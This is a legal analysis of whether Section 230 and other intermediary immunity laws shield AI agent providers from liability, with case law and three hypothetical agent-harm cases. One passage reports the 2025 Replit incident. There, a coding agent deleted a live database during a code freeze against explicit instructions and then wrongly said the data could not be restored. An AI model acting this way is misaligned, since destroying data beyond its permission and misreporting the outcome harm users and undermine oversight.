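# Does Intermediary Immunity Law Cover Harm Done by the Actions of AI Agents?

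## What immunity laws protect and what AI agents do

Intermediary immunity laws limit the liability of online companies for material that other people supply. Intermediaries are services that carry, store or display this material, such as message boards, video sites and web hosts. The best known immunity law is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996. If someone posts a libel on a message board, the victim can sue the author, but Section 230 will usually defeat a suit against the company that runs the board. Copyright law and the laws of other countries contain safe harbours, which protect a company only while it meets certain conditions, such as removing content after notice.

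An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in other systems, such as buying goods, changing databases and sending messages. When an agent does damage, the person who bears the loss may well want to sue the company that built it, and the company may argue that Section 230 protects it. Lawyers dispute whether a law written for message boards covers harm caused by an agent's actions.

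### From an instruction to an act

The model inside an agent produces text, and other software turns that text into an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a printer. The agent's program sends the model the request and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and blanks to fill in. A purchasing tool might have blanks for the product number, the quantity and the delivery address. The model then generates either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a structured command that names one tool and fills in its blanks.

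The program passes the command to the shop's ordering system, along with the user's login and payment details. That system processes the order as if a person had typed it, charges the card and returns a confirmation. The program adds the confirmation to the model's input, the model generates the next step, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. A long task can take hundreds of rounds, most of which nobody watches.

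So the choice and the execution happen in different places, and the execution often happens on someone else's computer. Between the two, the agent's program could refuse the command, cap the amount or ask the user to confirm. Some agents pause at this point, while others execute the command immediately.

The cases discussed here involve up to four parties. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent and offers it to others. A deployer is a business that uses the agent in its own operations or service, as an airline might on its booking site. The user is the person or business whose instructions the agent carries out. An outsider is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the provider or the user. One firm can be both deployer and user.

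### Three hypothetical cases

Three invented cases make the legal questions easier to test.

**Case A (hypothetical).** A user tells a shopping agent to buy one printer for under $200. The agent orders twenty, and the bill comes to $4,000 with delivery. The shop has done nothing wrong. The user wants the agent provider to cover the loss.

**Case B (hypothetical).** A firm uses a coding agent to work on its software. The agent issues a command that deletes the live database the firm's customers are using. The firm and its customers together lose $500,000. The firm is both deployer and user. Its customers have contracts with the firm but not with the agent provider.

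**Case C (hypothetical).** An agent with access to a user's email account falsely tells 300 business contacts that a supplier is insolvent. The supplier is an outsider that has no contract with the user or the provider and never chose to deal with the agent. The source of the falsehood is unspecified. The user may have typed it, the agent may have copied it from a web page, or the model may have made it up, and the difference could decide the case under Section 230.

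Case B has a real counterpart. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent wrote that he could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Because Lemkin recovered the data, nobody had to decide who would pay for its loss.

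### Why Congress passed Section 230

*Section 230* (2024), a Congressional Research Service overview by Valerie Brannon and Eric Holmes, traces the law to an old distinction in libel law between publishers and distributors. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had made the statement first, but a library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was circulating.

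Early online services fitted neither description well. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial court treated CompuServe as a kind of newsstand because it exercised no editorial control over the forum in question. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a plaintiff sued Prodigy for libel over messages that a third party had written on its message boards. Prodigy used automatic screening software and had "Board Leaders" who removed messages that broke its guidelines, but it pointed out that it could not read every message by hand before posting. The New York trial court still held that Prodigy was a publisher, because it had consciously chosen to control content and had thereby opened itself to greater liability.

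Together, the two decisions meant that a company did better in court if it did not moderate its message boards. Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy ruling, *Stratton Oakmont*, "backward" on the House floor. He and Representative Ron Wyden offered the amendment that became Section 230, and the congressional conference report named overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes. More broadly, Congress also wanted to keep the young internet largely free of regulation.

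The courts had to decide how far the new law went beyond *Stratton Oakmont*, and the first federal appeals court to take up the question read the law broadly, in Chief Judge Wilkinson's (1997) opinion in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous prankster posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran ran his business from that number and could not change it. AOL promised to remove the posting, but new ones appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

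Zeran argued not that AOL had written the advertisements, but that it knew about them once he had phoned and so was at least in the position of a newsstand that has been warned. Wilkinson rejected this argument, reasoning that distributors are also publishers, so the protection for publishers covers them with or without notice. Section 230 bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to run, delay, change or remove an item. *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content*, a news item from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), reports his practical reasoning that a service could not screen each of millions of postings and that the threat of liability would chill speech.

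Most federal appeals courts adopted *Zeran*, though some judges have since doubted whether "publisher" should be read so broadly. The decision's reasoning applies only partly to agents. AOL faced a huge number of messages written by strangers, while an agent provider's own system generates the commands and its own software handles each one before it takes effect. Checking those commands is a different task from reviewing strangers' messages, though not necessarily an easy one.

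### The text, the exceptions and the three-part test

The core of the official text, Congress' *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, is subsection (c). Under (c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user of an interactive computer service as the "publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider". Under (c)(2), providers and users are not liable for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", or for giving others the technical means to do so. An agent that filters abusive mail might come under (c)(2), but most agents perform tasks that don't restrict access to material, such as ordering printers, so the argument about them concerns (c)(1).

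Much depends on the definitions in subsection (f). An interactive computer service is any information service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts have read this definition broadly. Brannon and Holmes list Google, Facebook, Amazon, Craigslist, broadband companies and web hosts among those that qualify, and note that libraries and employers can too. An agent provider would probably also qualify if its customers use the agent through its servers.

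An access software provider offers software that does at least one of a list of things to content, such as filter, choose, analyze, digest, transmit, search, organize or translate it. Those verbs describe an agent quite well when it reads and summarizes a web page, but nothing on the list resembles buying an object or wiping a database. The list only helps determine what kind of service a company runs, however, and a company that meets the definition can still fail the other parts of the test.

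An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information. The phrase is broad, and a company can be an interactive computer service and an information content provider at the same time. Whether it counts as a content provider depends on its role in the particular information at issue.

Section 230 also protects users. Courts have applied it to an individual who posted someone else's article on a message board. So in case C, the owner of the email account might try to invoke it alongside the agent provider.

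Subsection (e) lists the laws that Section 230 leaves alone:

- federal criminal law;
- intellectual property law, though courts disagree on whether this includes state law as well as federal;
- state law that is consistent with Section 230 (inconsistent state law gives way);
- the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 and similar state laws;
- certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, which Congress added in 2018.

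The statute has no exception for breach of contract, negligence or defective products, the claims that people in cases A, B and C would most naturally bring. Whether it bars those claims therefore depends on the wording of (c)(1). Congress could change that wording, and on 18 March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee heard testimony on whether it should, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

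Courts turn (c)(1) into three questions:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
3. Does the claim arise from information that another information content provider supplied?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, (c)(1) gives no protection. For agents, the second and third questions are the hard ones. The second depends on what duty the plaintiff says the company broke, and the third on who created the information.

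Judges apply these questions to each claim separately, so a company can win on one claim and lose on another. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a trafficking victim sued Meta over Instagram. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a non-precedential ruling of 3 November that Section 230 barred her claims that Meta had failed to ban traffickers, verify ages or warn users. Section 230 did not bar her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tool without monitoring what users post. A court would therefore ask whether Section 230 covers a particular claim over a particular act, which makes it a little misleading to ask whether the law "covers AI agents".

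### Immunity and liability are separate questions

Most lawyers use "immunity" in the context of Section 230 to mean a rule that defeats a claim whether or not the defendant would otherwise be liable. That underlying liability depends on contract law, negligence law, defamation law and so on. People often confuse the two issues, assuming that a defendant without immunity must be liable or that a defendant with immunity would not have been liable anyway.

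A company without immunity does not necessarily have to pay. Section 230 creates no liability, so a plaintiff who gets past it still has to prove a wrong. Brannon and Holmes cite *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon against a claim over a defective product, but that Amazon was not liable anyway. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit sent the surviving claim back to the trial judge, who had considered only Section 230 and had yet to decide whether the claim was valid. The buyer in case A could likewise defeat the immunity argument and then lose, perhaps because he had accepted terms that made him pay for mistaken orders.

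A company can defeat a lawsuit without being immune. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court found a platform not liable under the Anti-Terrorism Act without relying on Section 230. Victims of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo sued a group of social media companies for radicalising the killer, and in November 2026 New York's highest court dismissed the suits against all of them. The law professor Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the grounds differed. Only the wins of Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan bear on the reach of immunity, because they rested on Section 230. Meta, Google, Reddit and the rest won because the plaintiffs had not shown proximate cause, the requirement that harm follow naturally and foreseeably from what the defendant did. In the majority's view, the killer's own decision broke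 the chain of causation.

Where immunity applies, it is strong. Zeran had warned AOL repeatedly, and his claim still failed. If a court held that Section 230 covered the emails in case C, the supplier would lose against the agent provider even with proof that the provider had known for months that its agent invented such things.

Section 230 offers weaker protection against the cost of litigation. Some immunities spare a defendant the trial itself, but the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (10 August 2026) that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. The court reasoned that Congress uses explicit words when it wants to create immunity from suit. A company that raises Section 230 and loses before the trial judge therefore has no automatic right to appeal immediately. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have decided the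 point directly, reached the same result in 2016.

Defenders of Section 230 criticized the ruling. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that small services will now have to pay to fight suits that the law ultimately bars. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argued that early dismissal is the whole value of the law, since the threat of a lawsuit can push a website to delete lawful speech. The concern about cost is fair, but the ruling is narrower than Masnick's title suggests. Trial judges can still dismiss a case early under Section 230, and a company that loses can still ask the judge's permission to appeal before the case ends. If the judge in case B refused both requests, the agent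 provider would have to defend the $500,000 claim to final judgment before an appeals court considered whether Section 230 had barred it.

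## When a claim treats a company as a publisher

Section 230 does not define "publisher", and many cases depend on what the court takes the word to mean. Under the broader of two competing readings, a company is immune whenever third-party information is part of the chain of events that led to the harm. Under the narrower one, it is immune only if the duty it allegedly broke would require it to monitor, alter or remove that information.

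Suppose a merchant lists a faulty battery on a shopping site, and the battery burns the buyer. On the broad reading, the site is immune because nobody would have bought the battery without the listing. On the narrow reading, the buyer can argue that the site should not have sold a dangerous battery and could have refused to ship it without changing the listing.

Judges rarely state the broad reading that plainly. They tend to borrow the phrase "traditional editorial functions" from *Zeran* and interpret it broadly. In the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Justice Wendlandt explained where each reading comes from. The broad reading relies on the dictionary definition of a publisher as someone whose business is publishing, so every choice about what to show, when and to whom is part of that role. The narrow reading comes from libel law,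 under which a publisher is liable for the contents of what it passes on.

Almost everything an AI agent does starts with information someone else supplied, such as a user's instruction or a shop's product page, so agent providers have good reason to prefer the broad reading.

### How the Ninth Circuit came to ask about duties

The narrow reading developed largely in the Ninth Circuit, beginning with *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted Yahoo profiles in her name, with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers began coming to her workplace expecting sex. Yahoo did not respond to her requests to remove the profiles. After a local news programme took up the story, Yahoo's director of communications phoned Barnes and promised to deal with the matter personally, but the profiles were still online two months later.

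Barnes claimed that Yahoo had taken on the job of removing the profiles and done it negligently. The court held that Section 230 barred this claim, because removing material is a publisher's work. But it allowed her to argue that Yahoo had broken a promise, because a promise binds whoever makes it, whether or not they are a publisher. The court looked at where the duty came from, whatever name the plaintiff gave the claim.

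Goldman objects in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* that the promise also concerned publishing, since Yahoo broke it by leaving the profiles up. He is right, because Yahoo could have kept its promise only by removing content. *Barnes* therefore does not quite fit the narrow reading defined above. Yahoo lost its immunity on that claim because it had voluntarily taken on the duty.

In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a claim for failure to warn. Two men used Model Mayhem, a networking site for models, to find women whom they lured to fake auditions, drugged and raped. The plaintiff alleged that the site's owner had known about the men before they attacked her and had told nobody. The court allowed her claim because the owner had not learned of the scheme from anything on the site and could have warned users without reading or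 removing their posts.

The owner pointed out that the men would never have found the plaintiff if the site had not published her profile. The court directly rejected the broad reading, replying that publishing is a but-for cause of nearly everything such a company is involved in. A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. If a but-for cause were enough for immunity, a website would have a defence to almost any claim.

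*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) applied the same approach to product design. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed that the app would reward them for passing 100. The parents sued Snap for negligent design, and the Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because Snap had built the filter itself and could have made the product safer without altering anything its users posted. In a footnote, the court said the parents could not have sued Snap for showing their sons other people's videos of speeding.

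Between those two decisions, the court ruled on booking transactions in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019). Santa Monica had prohibited rental platforms from processing bookings for homes not on the city's register. HomeAway and Airbnb argued that the law would force them to monitor their listings and remove unlawful ones. The court disagreed, because a platform could comply by checking each booking request against the register. Courthouse News reported Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's reasoning that booking requests are internal and nonpublic, unlike the listings that hosts write.

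Goldman thinks this ignores how such a business works, since no platform wants to advertise rooms it cannot rent out. He has a point commercially, but the city penalized bookings, and a platform that left an unlawful listing up but refused to book it would have broken no rule.

Trial courts have since applied the distinction to other local rules, and Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes two 2025 rulings with opposite results. New Orleans required Airbnb to verify a home's registration before arranging a booking. The court found no conflict with Section 230 because Airbnb could display any number of unlawful listings as long as it collected no booking fees for them. Clark County, Nevada, required platforms to verify listings before publishing them and to monitor them afterwards, and the court there accepted Airbnb's Section 230 argument. When an AI agent orders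 goods, its action is more like processing a booking than displaying a listing.

The Ninth Circuit drew these decisions together in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Two Facebook users had lost money to fraudulent advertisements, and they alleged that Meta had solicited the advertisers. The court asked where each duty came from and what it would make Meta do. A claim can survive if the duty comes from an agreement or from some role other than publishing, but not if the duty would force a company to monitor third-party content. The court therefore held that Section 230 barred the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but not the contract claims, which rested on Meta's terms of service.

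Back in the trial court, the judge allowed the users to argue that Meta had breached its duty of good faith by intentionally letting scams continue. Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, blames *Calise* for adding a "duty" element to the defence and doubts that Section 230 will recover. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote *Calise*, went further in a separate concurrence, urging the court to reconsider whether a need to monitor content should bar a claim at all.

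Companies still often win under this test. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered claims by victims of child sexual abuse whose images had circulated on the site. Goldman reports in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* that the court barred claims about slow removal and about search features that amplified the posts, but not a claim about a defective system for reporting them. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (April 2026), the court held that every claim brought by Rohingya plaintiffs over attacks and misinformation on Facebook in Myanmar treated Meta as a publisher.

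### Selling goods and taking payment

The two readings are easier to tell apart in cases about sales than in cases about social media, because a sale nearly always involves a listing, but the goods cause the harm.

In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a merchant sold a headlamp through Amazon, which stored and shipped it. The headlamp's batteries set a house on fire, and the insurer sued Amazon as the seller. The Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Zeran*, held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim did not depend on the content of the listing. Amazon still won because it had never owned the headlamp, so it was not a seller under Maryland law.

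The Third Circuit allowed one claim and barred another in a similar case, *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019). A ring on a dog collar broke, and the leash sprang back and blinded the dog's owner in one eye. She could not find the merchant, who had shipped the collar directly to her. The court let her sue Amazon for its part in selling a defective product. It held that Section 230 barred her claim that Amazon should have provided a warning, since that would have meant editing the merchant's listing. The decision's reasoning is useful, but it is not precedent, because the full court vacated the decision to rehear the case and the parties then settled.

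*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) went further in the buyer's favour. A replacement laptop battery exploded and badly burned Angela Bolger. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her money and shipped the battery in its own packaging. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. It also held that Section 230 was no defence, because Bolger's claim rested on what Amazon had done with the battery, not on the wording of the merchant's listing.

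Amazon's physical handling of the goods made *Erie* and *Bolger* easier to decide. In the litigation over casino-style apps, the question is whether taking payment is enough to put a claim outside the immunity. Users spend real money on virtual chips, and the plaintiffs argue that the games violate state gambling laws. According to Tech Digest's *court allows gambling lawsuits*, the plaintiffs accuse Apple, Google and Meta of collecting commissions of up to 30%.

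In 2022 Judge Edward Davila held that Section 230 barred claims about hosting and promoting the casino apps but not the claim about processing payments for chips. He conceded that "reasonable minds could differ" and allowed an immediate appeal, as MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Ask Appeals Court To Toss Claims Over Gambling Apps* reported. The Ninth Circuit declined to decide that appeal, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Rejects Quick Section 230 Appeal In Casino App MDL*. Davila ruled against the companies again in 2025 and again allowed an appeal. Apple (2026) and Meta (2026) filed their opening briefs on 10 April. The appeals were still pending in July, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, asked the court to rule for the plaintiffs. EPIC's *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) describes the companies as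 brokers of illegal transactions.

According to MediaPost, Apple argued in the earlier appeal that it would face no liability for the payments if the apps had different content. Apple also argued that the chips were themselves third-party content, no more real than the ghosts in Pac-Man. The first argument is too broad, because Airbnb could have made it in *HomeAway*, where whether a booking was unlawful depended entirely on which listed home the guest had picked.

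Apple could make a better argument, though. Santa Monica kept a register that a platform could check each booking against. If no state publishes a list of illegal gambling apps, Apple might have to examine the games themselves to know which payments to refuse, which looks much more like monitoring.

### Courts that protect the whole chain

In *United States v. eBay* (2024), a federal court applied the broad reading to an online marketplace. The federal government had sued eBay over sales of devices that defeat car emissions controls, along with illegal pesticides and paint strippers. Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed the case. She held that eBay had not sold the devices within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, because it neither owned nor possessed them. She also held that Section 230 protected eBay, because the government sought to hold it liable for merchants' listings. She reasoned that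 eBay's administrative and technical support for the merchants did not remove this protection, because the support was not what made the products unlawful.

On the narrow reading, the government could reasonably have replied that eBay could refuse to complete a sale without removing the listing. But eBay would first have had to work out which of its many listings were for illegal goods. The case therefore resembles Apple's more than Bolger's. The federal appeals court above Merchant's has since denied immunity to EZ Lynk, which distributed software for defeating emissions controls, but on the different ground that the company had allegedly collaborated with the software's makers.

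Courts have defended the broad reading most fully in cases about what social media companies recommend. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a white supremacist had murdered the plaintiff's father and eight other Black people at a church in Charleston. She argued that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had fed the killer racist material. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim. It compared the algorithm to a newspaper editor choosing articles for the front page, and reasoned that she could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another.

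*M.P.* gives the broad reading less support than its result suggests. Judge Rushing, in a separate opinion, used the libel-law meaning of "publisher" and still found that Section 230 barred the product claim, because she thought the plaintiff was really suing Facebook for spreading improper content. When the content itself causes the harm, the two readings often produce the same result.

New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, then considered a similar claim over the Buffalo shooting. *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) held by three votes to two that Section 230 protected every social media defendant. The plaintiffs said that they were suing over addictive design. Justice Lindley replied for the majority that nobody could plausibly claim the killer would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. He also thought that a company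 that was a publisher for the purposes of libel must be one for product liability when the facts were the same. The majority refused to follow *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which another court treated an algorithm's recommendations as the company's own speech.

The argument about libel is weaker than it looks. Immunity under Section 230 depends on whether a claim treats a company as a publisher, and two claims against the same company can differ on this. In *Barnes*, the negligence claim treated Yahoo as a publisher but the claim based on its promise did not, even though both concerned the same profiles.

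Justice Nowak's dissent listed changes the companies could have made without reviewing anyone's posts, such as fewer night-time notifications, better parental controls and easier ways to delete an account. He conceded that complaints about autoplay and endless feeds at least tangentially involved third-party content. On the further appeal, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Gupta Wessler (2026) argued for the narrow reading, writing in a heading that content can be part of the causal chain without making the duty a publisher's duty.

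New York's highest court dismissed the claims in November 2026 but did not settle which reading is right. Goldman counts the vote as 3–1–3 and notes that the unsigned majority opinion is only six paragraphs long. The court relied on Section 230 only for the four companies whose addictive features the complaints did not specify, and it dismissed the claims against the other companies on causation grounds. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that three dissenting judges would have let the families' case go forward.

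Judge Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive design. She also wrote that the court's own earlier test, which asked about "traditional editorial functions", did little to settle whether modern platforms' conduct counts as one. The court therefore left the Fourth Department's result in place without clearly endorsing its broad reading.

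### Massachusetts asks what caused the harm

In April 2026 the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts unanimously rejected the broad reading in a case over some of the same features. The state had sued Meta for designing Instagram to keep children using it compulsively. The state objected to the volume of notifications, endless scrolling, autoplay, posts that vanish after a day, and unpredictable rewards, such as new posts that appear only after a deliberate delay when a user swipes.

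Wendlandt held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for passing information to others and bases that liability on what the information said. The state's claim did not meet the second requirement, because the state alleged that the features kept children on Instagram whatever the posts contained. Section 230 therefore did not apply.

The Massachusetts version of the narrow reading depends on what caused the harm, whereas the Ninth Circuit's test in *Calise* depends on what a company would have to do to comply. Wendlandt accepted that endless scrolling and autoplay are publishing tools, so she did not rely on *Lemmon*, where the claim had nothing to do with publishing. In Massachusetts, a company can therefore lack immunity even when it is publishing in the ordinary sense of the word.

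The Massachusetts and New York rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the alleged harms were different. The Buffalo plaintiffs could not explain the murders without the racist posts, whereas Massachusetts complained of lost sleep and worse mental health, which endless scrolling might cause with almost any material. Meta cited cases in which courts had found immunity, and Wendlandt noted that in all but one of them the harm could be traced to what someone had posted. Rulings on age checks differ in the same way. The Massachusetts court allowed a claim that Instagram's age checks were ineffective, while the Ninth Circuit barred a trafficking victim's claim over Meta's failure to verify ages.

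### Are design claims content claims under another name?

Before *Calise*, Dickinson (2021) argued in *Rebooting Internet Immunity* that courts were applying a publishing rule to businesses that did much more than publish. Section 230 divides the internet into people who write content, services that provide access to it and users who read it. That division works for a message board, where the author is the obvious wrongdoer and the service could not review everything. It works less well for a company that arranges sales or delivers services, because such a company can cause harm that has nothing to do with failing to moderate posts.

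Dickinson also objects that the law treats the same conduct differently online and offline. A shopping mall and a website may both help someone buy a dangerous product, but only the website can invoke Section 230. He would bar only claims that would burden a company with moderating content. If the company could have prevented the harm in some other way, perhaps by redesigning its app, the injured person could sue it as they would an offline business.

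Dickinson's rule is close to the monitoring question in *Calise*, but the two would not always lead to the same result. Taken literally, the rule would have defeated Barnes's claim over the broken promise, because Yahoo could keep that promise only by moderating content.

Critics reply that a demand to redesign an app is often a demand to show people different posts. Goldman (2026) argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that choosing material and presenting it are one decision. A newspaper exercises the same judgment when it runs a story as when it puts the story on page one under a large headline. He says that if plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over how a site promoted a post instead of over the post itself, they will always do so, and the law will have no effect.

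TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that supported the companies in *Patterson*, adds that features like autoplay have no power of their own, since nobody would become addicted to an endless feed of videos of drying paint. Its brief quotes Justice Kagan's remark at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that "you can't present this content without making choices". TechFreedom suggests that the Supreme Court left Section 230 alone in that case partly because it could find no workable line. The Court gave a plainer reason in its opinion, which was that the plaintiffs had little or no valid claim to begin with.

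The drying paint example shows that the features need content to work, which even Massachusetts accepts. It doesn't settle whether needing content is enough for immunity, which is the point in dispute. A lawsuit over a product isn't necessarily about everything the product needs to work. For example, a gambler who sues the maker of a slot machine is not suing over the electricity that powers it.

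Goldman's objection has more force where a plaintiff can explain what was wrong with the design only by pointing to what it displayed. In *M.P.*, for example, the alleged defect was a preference for racist posts. The parents in *Lemmon*, however, could describe the danger of the Speed Filter without mentioning any post. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates free speech cases, proposed a similar distinction in *Patterson*. Its proposal would protect decisions that are inextricable from publication, including most uses of recommendation algorithms, but not other design or engineering decisions that cause harm.

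The objection is weak when a claim concerns defective goods. Bolger's battery would have burned her however the merchant had described it, so her claim did not depend on the description. Payments for casino chips are a harder case, because the product exists only inside the app and the state objects to what the app lets people do. An agent's acts raise the same difficulty to different degrees. Deleting a database causes harm regardless of what anyone wrote, while an email that falsely calls a company insolvent causes harm through its words.

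## When the harmful information comes from someone else

When a claim treats a company as a publisher, Section 230 protects the company only if "another information content provider" supplied the harmful information. A newspaper, for example, is immune for readers' comments on its website, but not for its own articles. AI companies that want immunity therefore have to explain why text their own models generated counts as someone else's.

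### What the list of verbs can prove

AI companies' best textual argument starts with access software providers, which the statutory text in the Office of Senator Warner's *Section 230 as a redline* lists among the services it protects. The wording in the National Security Archive's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* covers tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and tools that translate or reorganize it. Digests and translations use different words from the original, so Congress evidently expected some protected software to produce new wording. An AI company can argue that it would be odd to protect such software and then withdraw the protection when it produces that wording.

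The argument helps show that an agent provider is a protected kind of service. It does not establish who supplied the information, because a protected service can also be an information content provider, and the statute makes no exception for access software providers.

The list of verbs still has a use. Suppose a user puts a libellous German article through a translation program. The libel was already in the German, so the program's maker can say that someone else supplied it. But if the German article contains no libel and the program translates "acquitted" as "convicted", the libel came from the program.

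Justice Gorsuch drew a similar line at the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He suggested that AI generating poetry or polemics "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. His remark was not a ruling, but it used the same verbs that AI companies rely on to argue that such output is protected.

### Helping to make content unlawful

Several parties handle most online content, so courts need to distinguish a company that helped create it from one that only displayed it. The usual test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. Before using the site, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, choosing their answers from menus the company had written. Two fair housing groups sued the company, alleging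 illegal discrimination.

The Ninth Circuit held that the company was not immune for requiring those answers, or for a search system that used them to decide who saw which listings. It was immune for a box marked "Additional Comments", where users wrote whatever they liked, including some openly discriminatory demands. Chief Judge Kozinski explained that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". He gave the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a user's message saying that someone did not steal a painting. The editor creates the libel, even though the user wrote all the remaining words.

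Kozinski contrasted this with neutral tools. If someone types "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine, the search engine has not contributed to the discrimination. Cistulli, in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, treats material contribution and neutral tools as two tests, but they are better understood as two answers to one question, because calling a tool neutral is a way of saying that it did not help to make the content unlawful. (Roommates.com eventually won anyway. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.)

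*Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022) involved conduct closer to what AI models do. The defendants collected court files and other public records and sold reports based on them for background checks. The plaintiffs brought four claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred none of them. Two of the claims did not treat the defendants as publishers. The other two depended on the reports being inaccurate. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had removed details of criminal charges and substituted their own summaries. The court held that, if this was true, the defendants had materially contributed to the inaccuracies, even though the underlying records came from public authorities.

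In response, AI companies can cite *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019). Legitimate locksmiths complained that search engines presented scammers as local businesses. When a scammer's website gave only a vague location, the search engines turned it into a pin on a map, which looked more precise than what the scammer had written. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, still held that the search engines were immune, because they had translated the scammers' own information into another form and treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike.

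The two decisions are compatible. In *Marshall's Locksmith*, the scammers' web pages already falsely presented them as local. In *Henderson*, the alleged inaccuracy arose when the defendants condensed the records. A company can therefore substantially change the form of other people's information and remain immune, as long as the change does not make the information harmful.

### TikTok's recommendations as its own speech

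The Third Circuit went much further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a stranger's video of the challenge to her on its For You Page. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the recommendation was TikTok's own expression under the First Amendment, it was also TikTok's own information under Section 230. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video through a search.

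*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to clients, warns that if recommendation engines are unprotected, generative AI features may be at risk too. The warning is right, but *Anderson* is weak support for it. A newspaper editor who picks readers' letters expresses a judgment, though the readers still wrote the letters. Congress passed Section 230 largely to protect companies that made such choices, as Prodigy had when it removed messages. This is presumably why the New York and Fourth Circuit judges who considered recommendation algorithms in *Patterson* and *M.P.* took the opposite view from *Anderson*.

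An AI company would gain little if the Supreme Court overruled *Anderson*, because that case concerned TikTok's recommendation of a video that somebody else had filmed. When a model generates a new sentence, the company usually can't say that it merely recommended someone else's words.

### The rulings on generative AI

Most court decisions so far come from one federal trial court, the Northern District of California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that X did not lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate content. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses the court's remark that no authority supported denying protection to platforms that use AI. But *Ryan* does little to help a company whose model writes something harmful, because moderation concerns material that users have already posted.

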